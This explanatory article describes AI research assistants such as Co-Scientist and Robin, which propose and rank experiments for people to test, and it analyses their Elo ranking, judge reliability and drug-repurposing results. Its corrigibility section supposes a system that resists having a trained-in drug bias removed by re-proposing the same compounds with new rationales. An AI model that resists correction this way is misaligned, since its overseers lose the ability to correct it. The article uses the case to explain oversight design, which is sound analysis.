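# AI systems that propose experiments for people to run and interpret

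## How the work is divided between the system and people

Several research groups have built AI systems that read scientific papers, generate hypotheses and rank the experiments that could test them. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, such as finding a treatment for a disease that lacks a good one, and the system returns a ranked list of candidates with reasons and references. People then choose from the list, do the laboratory work and judge the results. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two such systems, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press summary of the two papers, describes the systems as tools to speed up researchers' work rather than replace them.

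A proposing system generates and ranks hypotheses and experiments but does not carry them out. People see only its top-ranked proposals, called the shortlist. Most published cases come from biomedicine, where people test proposals in a wet lab, a laboratory that works on physical samples such as cells or chemicals. A proposal is a hit if the experiment shows the effect it predicted. The main alternative is the closed loop, in which software proposes, runs and interprets experiments, then proposes more, all without waiting for a person.

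Systems that run their own experiments came before systems that propose experiments for people to run. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this closed loop to Adam, a robot scientist that he and his colleagues built to study what genes do in yeast. Adam held competing hypotheses as logical statements, picked experiments that would tell them apart, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor Eve, which the group described in 2015, did something similar for early drug discovery, using each batch of results to choose which compounds to screen next. Both worked inside narrow domains that people had prepared in advance. Language models widened the range of questions, and in 2024 The AI Scientist took machine-learning research from idea to manuscript entirely in software. Co-Scientist and Robin extended the approach to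 biology and can propose experiments on a great many diseases, but in King's comparison of systems they reach the physical world only through people, who do the bench work that Adam's robots did.

Google's Co-Scientist can be confused with Coscientist, a separate system that Daniil Boiko and colleagues published in 2023. As *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out, Coscientist plans chemistry experiments with the language model GPT-4 and, unlike Google's Co-Scientist, physically runs them on robotic or cloud-laboratory equipment.

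### Six decisions in one research cycle

One round of research involves at least six decisions. For example, a laboratory may want to find an existing drug that stops a resistant strain of bacteria from growing.

- Setting the goal means stating the question and the limits on an acceptable answer. The laboratory wants a drug that regulators have already approved, that works on this strain, and that it can test within three months.
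- Generating proposals means producing candidate hypotheses and experiments. Someone, or some program, writes down thirty drugs with a reason for each.
- Ranking means ordering the candidates by promise. A drug with two supporting studies goes above one with only a loose chemical resemblance to a known antibiotic.
- Selection is the human choice of what gets tested, from the shortlist or outside it. The head of the laboratory orders four drugs from the list and adds one of her own.
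- Execution means carrying out the experiment. A technician fills a plate with bacteria, adds the drugs and leaves it in an incubator overnight.
- Interpretation means deciding what a result shows and what to do next. A clear well may mean that the drug worked or that the technician forgot to add bacteria, and somebody has to decide whether to repeat the test.

People can easily overlook the work of setting a goal, which may continue after they type a question. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a *Nature* feature, describes a case at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student there, and her colleague Kalon Overholt asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is not properly controlled in most cancers. Before the system read any papers, they spent almost an hour correcting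 its version of their question. It had treated certain clusters of proteins as the drug when they were the target, and had assumed that the clusters always switch genes on, when some switch them off. Overnight, the system produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Weeks later, Pertl ran the request again with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate and got no viable hypothesis. The tighter limits are the most likely explanation, but this is a single secondhand account, and the same request can give different answers on different days.

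Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system converts a scientist's goal into a plan, which includes the criteria it later uses to judge its own hypotheses. A misread goal therefore distorts both the hypotheses and their ranking, and the ranking doesn't reveal the mistake because it uses the same mistaken criteria.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the cycle into six decisions, but its six are access to the specimen, preparation, choice of the next experiment, measurement, interpretation and confirmation. It does not count the objective, which it treats as an input from a person or institution. That scheme suits laboratories where machines handle the samples. When a system proposes experiments for people to run, much of the division of labour happens before anyone touches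 a sample, so generating, ranking and selection need separate entries. Xu and colleagues define confirmation as testing a claim on new evidence that played no part in suggesting it. This section includes confirmation under interpretation, as part of deciding what to do next.

### Who decides what in four arrangements

The table compares four ways of dividing the work. The chatbot in the first column is a general language model that a scientist asks one question at a time. An assay, mentioned in the third column, is a standard laboratory test.

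| Decision | Ordinary chatbot assistant | Co-Scientist | Robin | Closed-loop laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person | Person; the system turns the goal into a plan | Person names a disease; the system picks the mechanism and the assay | People, who also fix the permitted experiments |
| Generating proposals | Person, with suggestions on request | System; people can add ideas | System | Software, within the limits people set |
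| Ranking | Person | System | System | Software |
| Selection | Person | People | People | No human choice; software runs its own pick |
| Execution | Person | People | People | Robots |
| Interpretation | Person, with help on request | People | System first, then people | Software |

Published comparisons support most of these entries. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, list seven AI-scientist systems by stage and mark Robin's hypothesis generation as fully automated and its experiments as semi-automated with human feedback. The second label overstates the automation, because they also say that human researchers conduct the laboratory experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* likewise describes a person running the wet-lab experiment before Finch, Robin's data-analysis program, works on the raw data. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research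 Systems* (2026) has a matching entry for Co-Scientist, describing it as a hypothesis generator that works under a scientist's guidance and whose output needs laboratory validation.

The sources disagree about how similar Co-Scientist and Robin are. King puts them in the same row. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for allocating work and authority in research, groups Robin with the more autonomous systems and Co-Scientist with the collaborative ones. The interpretation row accounts for much of the difference. The press summary is misleading on this point because it credits both systems with interpreting experimental results. Gottweis and colleagues list agents for data-science tasks among Co-Scientist's future improvements, so the table assigns its interpretation to people. Robin does analyse data, but Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Robin*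 that Finch relies heavily on prompts from domain experts. A scientist on the team also analysed the same measurements separately.

Robin's user supplies only the name of a disease. When the team entered dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms and chose one, along with the assay for testing drugs against it. A specialist might reasonably regard that choice as the most important scientific judgement in the project, and Robin made it before any person chose a drug.

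Few laboratories fully achieve the type of system in the closed-loop column. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that classifies 26 AI-scientist systems by the stages they automate, finds that many cover execution and analysis but few close the loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that language-model systems with laboratory equipment can close parts of the loop within a bounded apparatus, which falls somewhat short of an unattended general scientist.

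King also offers a single scale of autonomy, from Level 0, where AI serves as an ordinary calculating tool, to Level 5, where a system finds its own problems and needs no human intervention in the discovery process. Co-Scientist and Robin fit his Level 2, in which a system joins several tasks but needs "substantial human selection, information transfer or approval". A closed-loop laboratory is Level 3. The scale gives a quick label but doesn't show which decisions have moved from people to the system. Xu and colleagues insist that the decisions in their account form a dependency graph, not a ladder: a scripted platform can prepare samples and take measurements while a person chooses the experiments and reads the results, and an optimisation program can choose the experiments while a person prepares every sample. These two laboratories are about equally automated, but mistakes will enter at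 opposite ends of the process.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

According to Nature Asia, both the Google and FutureHouse teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop. That phrase is vague unless the decision is named, because it can refer to any of the six decisions.

In BOARS, an automated materials experiment described in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026), an operator changes the software's search goal during the run by voting measurements up or down as they arrive. Luo and colleagues note that experts must verify the output of Carl and Zochi, two AI assistants for computer-science research, before experiments begin, before the writing begins and after the writing ends. Robin needs people to do the lab work. According to *Position* (2026), people still supply the research question and evaluate the final product even when a pipeline automates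 everything from idea to manuscript. By that standard, all four columns of the table have a human in the loop.

The amount of work people do can change within one project, even if every experiment counts as keeping an expert in the loop. In their first leukaemia experiments, Gottweis and colleagues had experts guide Co-Scientist and then choose drugs from its top thirty. In a later test, they withheld expert feedback while the system generated and ranked candidates, and experts then chose three to test in the laboratory.

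The term "closed loop" is also used inconsistently. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) uses it for research in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against incoming results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Under the definition above, this is not a closed loop, because each round waits for a human choice. For anyone setting up or judging such a system, asking who makes each of the six decisions and who can overrule it is more useful than relying on the term.

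### Why people keep proposing and doing apart

People still run the experiments partly because of the limits of laboratory equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that laboratory robots tend to be either well integrated but mechanically narrow, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI agent. Gottweis and colleagues mention laboratory automation only as a distant prospect for Co-Scientist, and Robin writes outlines of experiments that a person must turn into exact protocols. Another reason is that someone has to answer for a finding. King lists moral responsibility, along with a sense of which questions are important, among the things in which human scientists remain superior. Safety also matters. King writes that a false sentence in a document is undesirable, whereas a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people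 at risk. When a system only proposes experiments, a bad proposal has to get past several people before it can cause such harm.

Better robots would remove the first of these reasons and make the last more pressing. Both teams expect better robots. Ghareeb and colleagues want later versions of Robin to write protocols that need minimal human translation, and Gottweis and colleagues foresee a closed-loop, autonomous Co-Scientist "in the fullness of time". These plans are hard to reconcile with a promise that a scientist will always be in the loop, unless the scientist's role eventually shrinks to setting goals.

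*Nature* ran an editorial alongside the two papers titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, goes further and doubts that science needs autonomous research tools, because they may do more harm than slower, human-centred research. A philosopher of science, writing in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, argues that AI systems lack common sense and so recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments. That is a reason for people to select the experiments, but much less a reason for people to carry them out. The two *Nature* papers cannot settle whether AI needs humans to do good science, because people chose the drugs and ran the assays in their laboratory tests, and nobody tried the same work without them. King expects machines to take over far more of the cycle, but still separates what a system can do from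 what its operators should let it do, since a highly capable system may run under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

### Corrigible systems and correctable arrangements

Close supervision is useful only if it lets people correct mistakes, and corrigibility and correctability both affect whether they can. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. The whole arrangement, including the people, equipment and working habits around the software, is correctable if people can notice mistakes in time to stop or undo them.

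Suppose a proposing system came out of training with a strong bias towards one family of drugs and would resist any attempt to remove the bias. If told to drop the family, it would propose the same compounds again with a new rationale. Such a system is not corrigible, but the arrangement it is part of can still be corrected, because the system can only give a laboratory a list. The researchers can discard the list, test a drug that was never on it, consult a second system, or switch the first one off. The results of a cell assay also depend on the compound, not on the system's argument for it. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* makes this point about Robin, whose laboratory assays test a hypothesis outside the software that produced it.

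This protection is temporary. It depends on people being able to recognise a bad proposal without the system's help, and Infobae reports a concern that judging an AI-generated idea may take more knowledge than ever just as students get fewer chances to acquire it. It also depends on the laboratory still having its own ideas to fall back on, and on the system having no other way to act. That last condition can change in an afternoon if someone connects the software to a liquid-handling robot to save a week of pipetting. The arrangement would then be much harder to correct, even though the model itself had not changed.

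A fully corrigible program can still cause losses if nobody is supervising it. A program that drives a robot through four hundred experiments over a weekend might stop whenever anyone told it to, but if nobody looks until Monday, the samples are gone, and some of them may be irreplaceable. For this reason, Xu and colleagues assess laboratory automation as a connected system that includes human decisions, so that a platform's label does not hide who is responsible for its objectives, for recovery after a failure and for confirming its findings.

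## How the system generates and ranks proposals

A system that only gives a laboratory a list of proposals still affects the work through which proposals it includes and how it ranks them. Co-Scientist uses several programs that all run on Google's Gemini language model. Some write hypotheses, others look for faults in them, and one compares them in pairs to rank them. The ranking therefore depends on Gemini's assessment of hypotheses it also generated.

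### What the scientist types in

A scientist starts a run by entering a research question in a prompt box. The tool then asks the scientist questions until it has a complete research goal, according to *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, Google's guide to the version it now offers researchers. The goal includes a research challenge (the problem and what would count as success), focus areas (where the system should look), and preferences (how the scientist wants the research done and any limits on an acceptable answer).

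For the laboratory with the resistant bacteria, the challenge might be to find a drug that can stop the strain's growth at a dose patients already tolerate. The focus areas might be the bacterial membrane and the pumps that bacteria use to expel antibiotics. The preferences would restrict the search to approved drugs and to tests that take less than three months.

The tool turns these answers into a specification, which the scientist can check before starting the run. Checking takes a few minutes, while a run can take several hours. The Whitehead researchers found the drug and target swapped in their specification. Had they not checked it, their overnight run would have produced proposals for the wrong problem. The scientist then picks a Standard run, which Google recommends for testing and refining a goal, or an Advanced run, which goes deeper and may return more varied suggestions. Each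 user can have three Standard runs and one Advanced run in progress at once.

### What each agent does

An agent here is a copy of the language model with its own instructions and tools. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), describes six specialised agents that generate, debate and evolve ideas. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into steps, assigns work to the agents, and runs many agents in parallel.

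The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. For the resistant bacteria, it might propose that a common blood-pressure drug would block the pumps and let an old antibiotic work again. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are and groups them, which helps stop many versions of the pump idea from crowding out other hypotheses.

The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues describe several kinds of review, starting with a quick one that discards obviously flawed hypotheses without searching the literature. A fuller review looks for published evidence and checks whether the idea is new. The most thorough splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. For the pump idea, the assumptions are that this strain has the pumps, that the drug binds to them, and that it does so at a safe dose. The proposal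 fails if any of these is false.

The Ranking agent runs the tournament. The Evolution agent takes the leading hypotheses and simplifies them, combines them or fills gaps in their reasoning. It adds each new version to the pool alongside the original, so a bad rewrite does little harm unless it ranks above the original.

The Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms in reviews and debates and adds them to the other agents' instructions. If a common criticism is that a drug works only at toxic doses, later hypotheses should take dose into account. This improves the output without retraining the model, but it can also spread errors, because a mistaken criticism that appears often enough will influence every agent. At the end of the run, the same agent writes the research overview that the scientist reads.

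Google DeepMind reports that the system can explore thousands of research directions and spends most of its computation checking hypotheses. The scientist receives a report with a ranked list of proposals, a summary, background material and a copy of the run's specification.

### How the tournament works

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a method from chess. Hypotheses are paired in matches, and a language model picks the winner of each. A hypothesis's rating goes up when it wins and down when it loses, by an amount that depends on the strength of its opponent.

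Gottweis and colleagues give every new hypothesis a rating of 1,200. The Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, judging their novelty, their correctness and how easily an experiment could test them. For hypotheses near the top of the ranking, it simulates a scientific debate over several turns before choosing a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison, which uses less computation. The agent tends to pair similar hypotheses, and it compares new and highly ranked ones more often.

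Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the system can calculate how likely A is to win from their ratings, Ra and Rb. Elo calls this the expected score:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

Two hypotheses with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A hypothesis that is 400 points ahead has an expected score of about 0.91, so it should win ten matches out of eleven. After the match, the system updates A's rating:

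New rating of A = Ra + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K limits how far one match can move a rating. The example below uses K = 32, a common value in chess.

Suppose hypothesis A, the blood-pressure drug, has a rating of 1,300, and hypothesis B, which proposes that an antifungal drug would break open the bacterial membrane, has 1,200. Then (Rb − Ra) / 400 is −100 / 400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so A's expected score is 1 / 1.56, or 0.64, and B's is 0.36.

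If the judge picks A, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, and B loses the same amount, so the ratings become 1,311.5 and 1,188.5. If the judge picks B, the ratings change more because the result was less expected. A loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and B gains the same amount, so the ratings become 1,279.5 and 1,220.5. B would have to beat A three times in a row to overtake it.

This method lets the system rank a large pool without comparing every possible pair. A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 pairs, and debating each one would take a great deal of computation. But hypotheses near the bottom are compared less often, so their ratings are less precise. A good idea that loses its first two comparisons, perhaps because its write-up was vague, may never be compared often enough to recover.

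### What a rising rating shows

A high rating means the judge preferred a hypothesis to others in the same run. It doesn't measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, and ratings from separate runs can't be compared directly. A hypothesis rated 1,500 against weak competitors may be worse than one rated 1,350 against strong ones.

The top rating will also rise during a run even if the judge has no skill. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200, and a match only moves points from the loser to the winner. If the judge decided each match by flipping a coin, some hypotheses would still have lucky streaks, and one would end up well above 1,200. A ranked list with a clear leader is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell good ideas from bad. A practical test is to run the same goal twice and see whether similar proposals come out on top. If they don't, much of the order is noise, though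 agreement wouldn't prove that the proposals are right.

The judge also shares the other agents' blind spots because they all run on the same family of models. If many papers repeat a mistaken claim about how the bacterial pumps work, the Generation agent may build on it, the Reflection agent may find published support for it, and the Ranking agent may favor the resulting proposal. Searching the literature helps if a correction has been published, but only an experiment can reveal a mistake that nobody has found yet.

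### Google's evaluations of the ranking

To check whether higher ratings go with better answers, Google's developers used questions with known answers: the diamond set of GPQA, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) reports that higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct, and that the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge does better than chance. But scientists use Co-Scientist on questions that nobody has answered yet, so the GPQA questions differ from the ones it is meant for.

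The developers also tested whether more computing time produces better hypotheses. Across 203 research goals, the highest rating and the average rating of the top ten both rose during the runs. Review and revision may explain part of the rise, but some of it would occur anyway because a longer run gives the system more attempts and the leading hypotheses more matches to win. Gottweis and Natarajan call the result an improvement in "self-rated quality" and note that the rating is not based on independent ground truth.

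Seven experts supplied 15 open research goals in their fields, along with their best guesses at the solutions. Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses and the hypotheses of other leading models of early 2025. The comparison favours Co-Scientist, though, because its agents spend the whole run revising hypotheses to win under this kind of judging, while the experts wrote their guesses without that feedback. The result shows that the system is good at satisfying a language-model judge, but not whether the experts' guesses would have done worse in a laboratory.

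Human ratings are more informative here, but there are few of them. On 11 of the goals, experts rated answers from Co-Scientist and several other models for novelty and impact, and ranked them by overall preference. Co-Scientist did best on all of these measures. Gottweis and colleagues report that it averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 out of 5 for impact. Its average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 is best, so the experts preferred another model's answer on several goals. Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small and add that the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, but 11 goals are too few to establish how closely.

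One test came closer to real research. Scientists at Imperial College London had worked out how a family of mobile DNA elements spreads among many species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist the topic, and it proposed that the elements interact with the tails of different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), as the team's experiments had already shown. The success can't be due to lenient judging, because the laboratory result existed before the system ran. But this is a single case, and the scientists picked a question they knew had an answer. Gottweis and Natarajan credit the system's ability to draw on decades of open-access papers, which suggests that it will do less well where little has been published.

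### How well language models judge hypotheses

Other groups have compared language-model judges with scientists, and their results help to show how far to trust the order of a shortlist. The most favourable result comes from *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which models compete to produce the better hypothesis. Experts and a language-model judge independently evaluated 1,500 pairs. The two resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means that they put about 95 of every 100 pairs of items in the same order. In biomedical science, however, tau was only 0.53, or agreement on about 77 pairs in 100, where chance would give 50.

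Even the higher figure is weak evidence about a single shortlist. *Before the Action* ranks whole systems on results averaged over many matches, which removes much of the error in individual judgements. A scientist choosing between the fourth and fifth proposals on a list doesn't get that benefit. The benchmark also includes a check against peer review. In machine learning, hypotheses from accepted conference papers did better against the models' hypotheses than those from rejected papers, but the typical difference in win rate was only 4 percentage points.

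*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports much less favourable results. The study gave three language models the rubric and rating scale that human authors had used to rate research ideas. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, whether or not the prompt told the model to act as a scientist. The models came closest to the experts when estimating whether a hypothesis was true, and did especially badly on novelty.

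One reason to use a tournament is that the judge must pick a winner, so it can't give both hypotheses the same favorable score. But if the judge can barely tell them apart, the resulting ranking will look precise even though it is based on very little information.

Language models may be poor judges of whether a proposal is feasible. In the evaluation of *HypER* (2025), a model trained to generate hypotheses from the literature, experts and a language-model judge rated the same 15 hypotheses. Their ratings agreed moderately on clarity and impact, less well on originality, and essentially not at all on feasibility, where the rank correlation was −0.08. Fifteen hypotheses are too few to settle the matter, but the result is plausible because feasibility often depends on equipment, staff and budgets that don't appear in published papers. A laboratory should therefore judge feasibility itself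 before acting on the top-ranked proposals.

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) tests whether a model can pick out the hypothesis that experts pursued from several plausible ones. A score calculated from the model's raw numerical outputs did better than asking the model for a verdict, so a language model may contain more information about a hypothesis than its stated judgement does. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who sometimes pursue hypotheses that turn out to be false.

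### Screening dangerous research goals

A system that helps people find drugs for resistant bacteria could also help someone make bacteria more resistant. Co-Scientist therefore checks the research goal for safety before it generates any hypotheses, and checks the hypotheses as it generates them, in case a harmless-looking goal produces dangerous ones. Gottweis and colleagues tested the first check with 1,200 adversarial research goals on 40 topics, and the system rejected all of them.

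A perfect score on a test that the developers wrote is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the system would refuse legitimate work. That matters to a laboratory that studies pathogens, because its requests may resemble dangerous ones. The score also doesn't show what happens when a user splits a dangerous project into several questions that look harmless. For the 2026 release, Google DeepMind reports independent evaluations for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. It used the findings to develop classifiers, programs that flag unethical goals and reduce the chance that unsafe information reaches the user. The announcement gives no rates of missed or mistaken refusals, so an institution that needs those figures would have to run its own tests.

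Developer screening also doesn't replace a laboratory's own safety review. Google's usage policy (Google, 2026) makes users responsible for all further testing and prohibits relying on the output in ways that could expose people to risk.

### What changed between the preprint and the release

The February 2025 preprint described a research system that Google offered to selected organisations. The system that individual researchers can now apply to use differs in several ways that affect how people use it.

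| | February 2025 | 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Research organisations, through a Trusted Tester programme | Individual researchers, through an interest form that doesn't guarantee a place; selected companies and US national laboratories have previewed an enterprise version |
| Entering the goal | A description in ordinary language, which the system turns into a plan | An interview that produces a specification the user can read |
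| Outside sources | Web search and specialised AI models | Web search plus databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins |
| Output | Hypotheses, a research overview and experimental protocols | A full leaderboard with ratings, sorted into High Potential and Non-Viable, with background material and a summary |
| Published safety testing | 1,200 adversarial research goals | Independent misuse evaluations and custom classifiers |

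Google DeepMind announced the release on 19 May 2026 and planned to begin the rollout in the following weeks. On 9 June, *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) still described the tool as upcoming.

The published measurements of ratings and expert preferences come from a system built on Gemini 2.0, and they compare it with models that newer ones have since surpassed. The product's release announcement lists the model only as "Gemini", without a version. A newer model may well judge hypotheses better, but a laboratory can't assume that the 2025 figures apply to the tool it is using.

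Google's researchers have also begun to extend the system beyond making proposals. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Schmidgall and colleagues connected a specialised version to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin layers of material from vapour. Because that version helps run experiments as well as propose them, the safeguard of having people do all the physical work applies to it less.

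### Choices the user makes

Users can't change how the agents work, but they control several settings that strongly affect the shortlist.

The most important choice is how narrow to make the goal. Google advises researchers to be as precise as possible, and precision gives the judge something definite to compare. A goal such as "Find treatments for resistant infections" leads to proposals that are hard to rank because they solve different problems. Yet the Whitehead student who added the deadlines and budget of a doctorate got no viable hypothesis. A sensible compromise is to be strict about fixed limits, such as the use of approved drugs or a particular strain, and to leave the mechanism open. Equipment is often a fixed limit too. Schmidgall and colleagues had their system adapt recipes for growing three semiconductors to the constraints of the laboratory, and each material grew on the first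 attempt.

The user should also state what makes a proposal good, because the judge will otherwise apply general criteria. Google Cloud's *Ideate with Idea Generation agent* describes a related tool that drafts a list of requirements from the user's goal and lets the user revise it before the tournament begins. One example requirement is that users must be able to test the idea within two weeks. In Hypothesis Generation, such requirements fit naturally in the preferences.

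Scientists can also add their own hypotheses to the pool. This brings in unpublished knowledge, such as an odd result from last month's experiment, and lets the system criticise an idea before anyone spends money on it. However, the system may spend much of the run improving the scientist's favourite, since the Evolution agent builds on hypotheses that do well. A hypothesis based on an unpublished observation may also lose to a weaker one that more papers support. A laboratory with time for two runs can do one without its own ideas and one with them, then compare the results. It should keep its own hypothesis under consideration even if the tournament ranks it low.

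The best length for a shortlist depends partly on how much time people have to read it. If an expert needs half an hour to check a proposal and its references, thirty proposals take about two working days. The released tool shows the full leaderboard, so users decide how far down to read. A fixed cut-off can be arbitrary, because a 20-point gap in ratings gives the higher hypothesis an expected score of only 0.53, barely better than even. Proposals with similar ratings are therefore best treated as tied. The top ten may also contain three ideas in several versions rather than ten different ideas. In that case, reading one version of each and then going further down the list will often be more useful than reading every variant.

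The last choice is whether to look at proposals that the system rejected. Reading the whole Non-Viable list would defeat the purpose of ranking, but a small sample is worth reading because the reasons for rejection can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the shortlist. For example, if the system read "approved drugs" as "approved antibiotics" and rejected every antifungal drug, the top of the list would look reasonable, and only the rejected proposals would show the error. When the system discards nearly everything, as it did with 107 of the Whitehead team's 108 strategies, the sample should be larger. Users can ask the tool's built-in agent to explain a rejection, but a language model writes the explanation too, so they should check it against the cited papers.

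## Choosing which proposals to test

After the system ranks its proposals, people decide which ones to test. A laboratory can usually test only a handful, so this choice largely determines what it will learn. Evidence on how well people choose comes from two small drug studies, a randomised study of research ideas in computer science, and a large survey of scientists.

### Five drugs for leukaemia

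Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its thirty top-ranked candidates to test in the laboratory, favouring drugs with a plausible mechanism against this cancer and some earlier laboratory evidence. The team added each drug to leukaemia cells in a dish and measured how many cells survived at different doses. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin were hits, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate were not.

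Laboratories usually report such results as an IC50, the concentration that halves cell survival, so a lower IC50 means that less of the drug is needed. Binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar in MOLM-13, a standard line of leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues describe the effective concentrations as clinically applicable, meaning that doctors could plausibly reach them in patients.

All three hits were known drugs. Regulators had already approved binimetinib for melanoma and pacritinib for myelofibrosis, another bone marrow disease, and doctors had tried both in early trials with leukaemia patients. Pacritinib blocks a growth signal called FLT3, and MOLM-13 cells carry a mutation that keeps FLT3 switched on, so a specialist would have expected the drug to work on them. Cerivastatin's manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after patients died from muscle breakdown, so doctors could not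 prescribe it despite a good result in a dish.

Choosing drugs with earlier evidence is a sensible way to get hits, but it makes it hard to tell how much Co-Scientist contributed, because the system had read the same evidence that persuaded the oncologists. The experts had guided the system during this round too.

A later round dealt with part of this problem. The team looked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and experts chose KIRA6, leflunomide and nanvuranlat from among them. KIRA6 was the clear hit, with an IC50 of 13 nanomolar in the KG-1 cell line, 517 in MOLM-13 and 817 in HL-60. The dose needed varied more than sixtyfold between cell lines, so it is unclear how many patients' cancers would respond. KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound, not an approved drug, so the result is closer to finding a new target than a new use for a medicine. It is still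 better evidence for the system than the first round, because nobody could have picked KIRA6 by looking up which drugs had already worked.

How impressive three hits out of five are depends on how often other drugs an oncologist might reasonably have tried would pass the same test. If 10% of them would pass, picking five at random would give three or more hits less than 1% of the time. If 40% would pass, it would happen about a third of the time. Many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish at some dose, so the higher figure is not absurd. The study's first round had no comparison group, such as drugs that oncologists chose without the system or drugs from the bottom of its list, so the results can't show which figure is closer. Three hits out of five is also compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 15% to 95% (exact 95% confidence interval).

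### Five drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, compared Co-Scientist's choices with his own in a search for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), he asked Co-Scientist to suggest three drugs and explain its reasoning, and he picked two himself. His laboratory then tested all five on living human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate, but neither of his did.

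*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), the paper that Peltz's team published on the work, covers 25 drugs, including these five. The team tested them in organoids, small clusters of several liver cell types that imitate the organ. Five of the 25 showed significant activity against fibrosis: the two from Co-Scientist and three that earlier researchers had characterised. The three known drugs show that the organoids can detect a drug that works. Human research had therefore supplied more of the successful drugs than Co-Scientist had, although Peltz was not counting the known drugs in his comparison.

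The best of the system's suggestions was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Google DeepMind reports that the drug blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. In the paper, the 91% refers to changes that a scarring signal called TGFβ causes in the structure of chromatin, the packaging around DNA, not to a reduction in scar tissue. Peltz told PsyPost, a science news site, that his team was still gathering data on whether vorinostat can reduce existing fibrosis, which most patients who need treatment already have.

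Peltz picked his own two candidates because they had more published support than the alternatives. That is a reasonable rule, but a laboratory head who draws on unpublished results and hunches might choose differently. The experiment therefore compared Co-Scientist with one person choosing the best-supported candidates in the literature. It suggests that the most studied candidates are not always the best, since one of the system's hits had appeared in only a handful of papers on liver fibrosis.

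It is also unclear whether the laboratory tested three drugs or three classes of drug. Google DeepMind writes of three drugs, while PsyPost describes three classes, each aimed at a different protein that controls gene activity. Two, which block the proteins HDAC and BRD4, showed promise. The third, which blocks DNMT1, did not, and one compound in it was too toxic to study further. If the laboratory tried several compounds in a class, that class had several chances to produce a hit.

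### How much a two-to-nothing result proves

If the source of a proposal made no difference, and two of Peltz's five drugs would have worked whoever chose them, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time.

Of the five drugs, three were the system's and two were Peltz's, and the two that worked were both the system's. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only the system's drugs, so a system with no skill would get this result 3 times in 10. That is not the same as a 30% probability that the system has no skill, but it does make the result only weak evidence of skill.

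A modestly larger comparison would have given much stronger evidence. If the system had proposed six drugs with four hits, and Peltz four drugs with none, a gap that large would arise by chance only one time in 14. If the system had proposed nine drugs with six hits, and Peltz six drugs with none, it would arise about one time in 60. That comparison would have taken 15 drugs, fewer than the 25 the laboratory tested in total.

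Selective reporting weakens the evidence further, because companies and laboratories are more likely to publicise a comparison that the AI system won. If ten laboratories each ran a five-drug comparison like this one, with two working drugs and an AI system that had no skill, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got the same two-to-nothing result. Nobody knows how many laboratories have tried, so anyone running such a test has good reason to announce it beforehand.

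The drug studies show that people can find active compounds on a machine's shortlist, but they provide very little evidence about whether that success came from the list or from how people chose from it.

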